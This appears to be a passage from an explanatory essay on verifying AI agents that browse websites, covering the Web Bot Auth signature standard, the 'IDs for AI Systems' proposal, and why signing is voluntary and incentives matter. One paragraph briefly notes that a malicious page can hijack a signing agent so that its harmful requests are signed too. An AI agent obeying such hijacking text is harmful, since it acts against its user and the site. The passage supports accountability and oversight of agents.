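A technical remedy is for agents to identify themselves in a way that others can't fake. Web Bot Auth, a proposed web standard, does this with digital signatures. An agent's operator creates a pair of linked keys, keeps one private and publishes the other. The agent signs each request with the private key, and the website checks the signature with the public key. An impostor can copy a user-agent string, but can't produce a valid signature without the private key.

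With signatures, the supplier could regain much of the control an API offers. The supplier could recognise the firm's agent, limit how fast it works, keep it off the page for changing addresses, log its visits and block it without locking out the bookkeeper. The agent could keep using the ordinary website, so the supplier wouldn't need to build a separate API.

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes identifying particular instances of an AI system, such as a single chat session, and giving people who deal with an instance access to information about it, which could include its safety certifications or whom to contact if it malfunctions. A signature that names only Perplexity would show Amazon which company built the agent. An ID for the session could also help an investigator separate one faulty purchase from millions of normal ones.

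Neither method shows that an agent is behaving well. If a malicious page hijacks an agent that signs its requests, the agent's software will sign the harmful requests too. A signature also doesn't show that the user wanted a particular purchase, though it makes it easier to find out afterwards who was responsible.

The larger limit is that signing is voluntary. People's browsers don't normally sign requests this way, so an agent that omits its signature looks like a person. The site's owner could refuse all unsigned requests, but that would exclude ordinary customers unless their browsers also adopted signatures or they proved some other way that they were human. Such proof could make it harder to browse anonymously. A milder rule would leave most pages open and, at checkout, require either a recognised agent or confirmation from the customer.

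Developers also need a reason to sign their agents. If shops use signatures mainly to exclude agents, developers who comply will lose customers to those who don't. A supplier could instead give signed agents a benefit, such as faster access to invoices, and ask unsigned visitors for an extra code before they change a delivery address.
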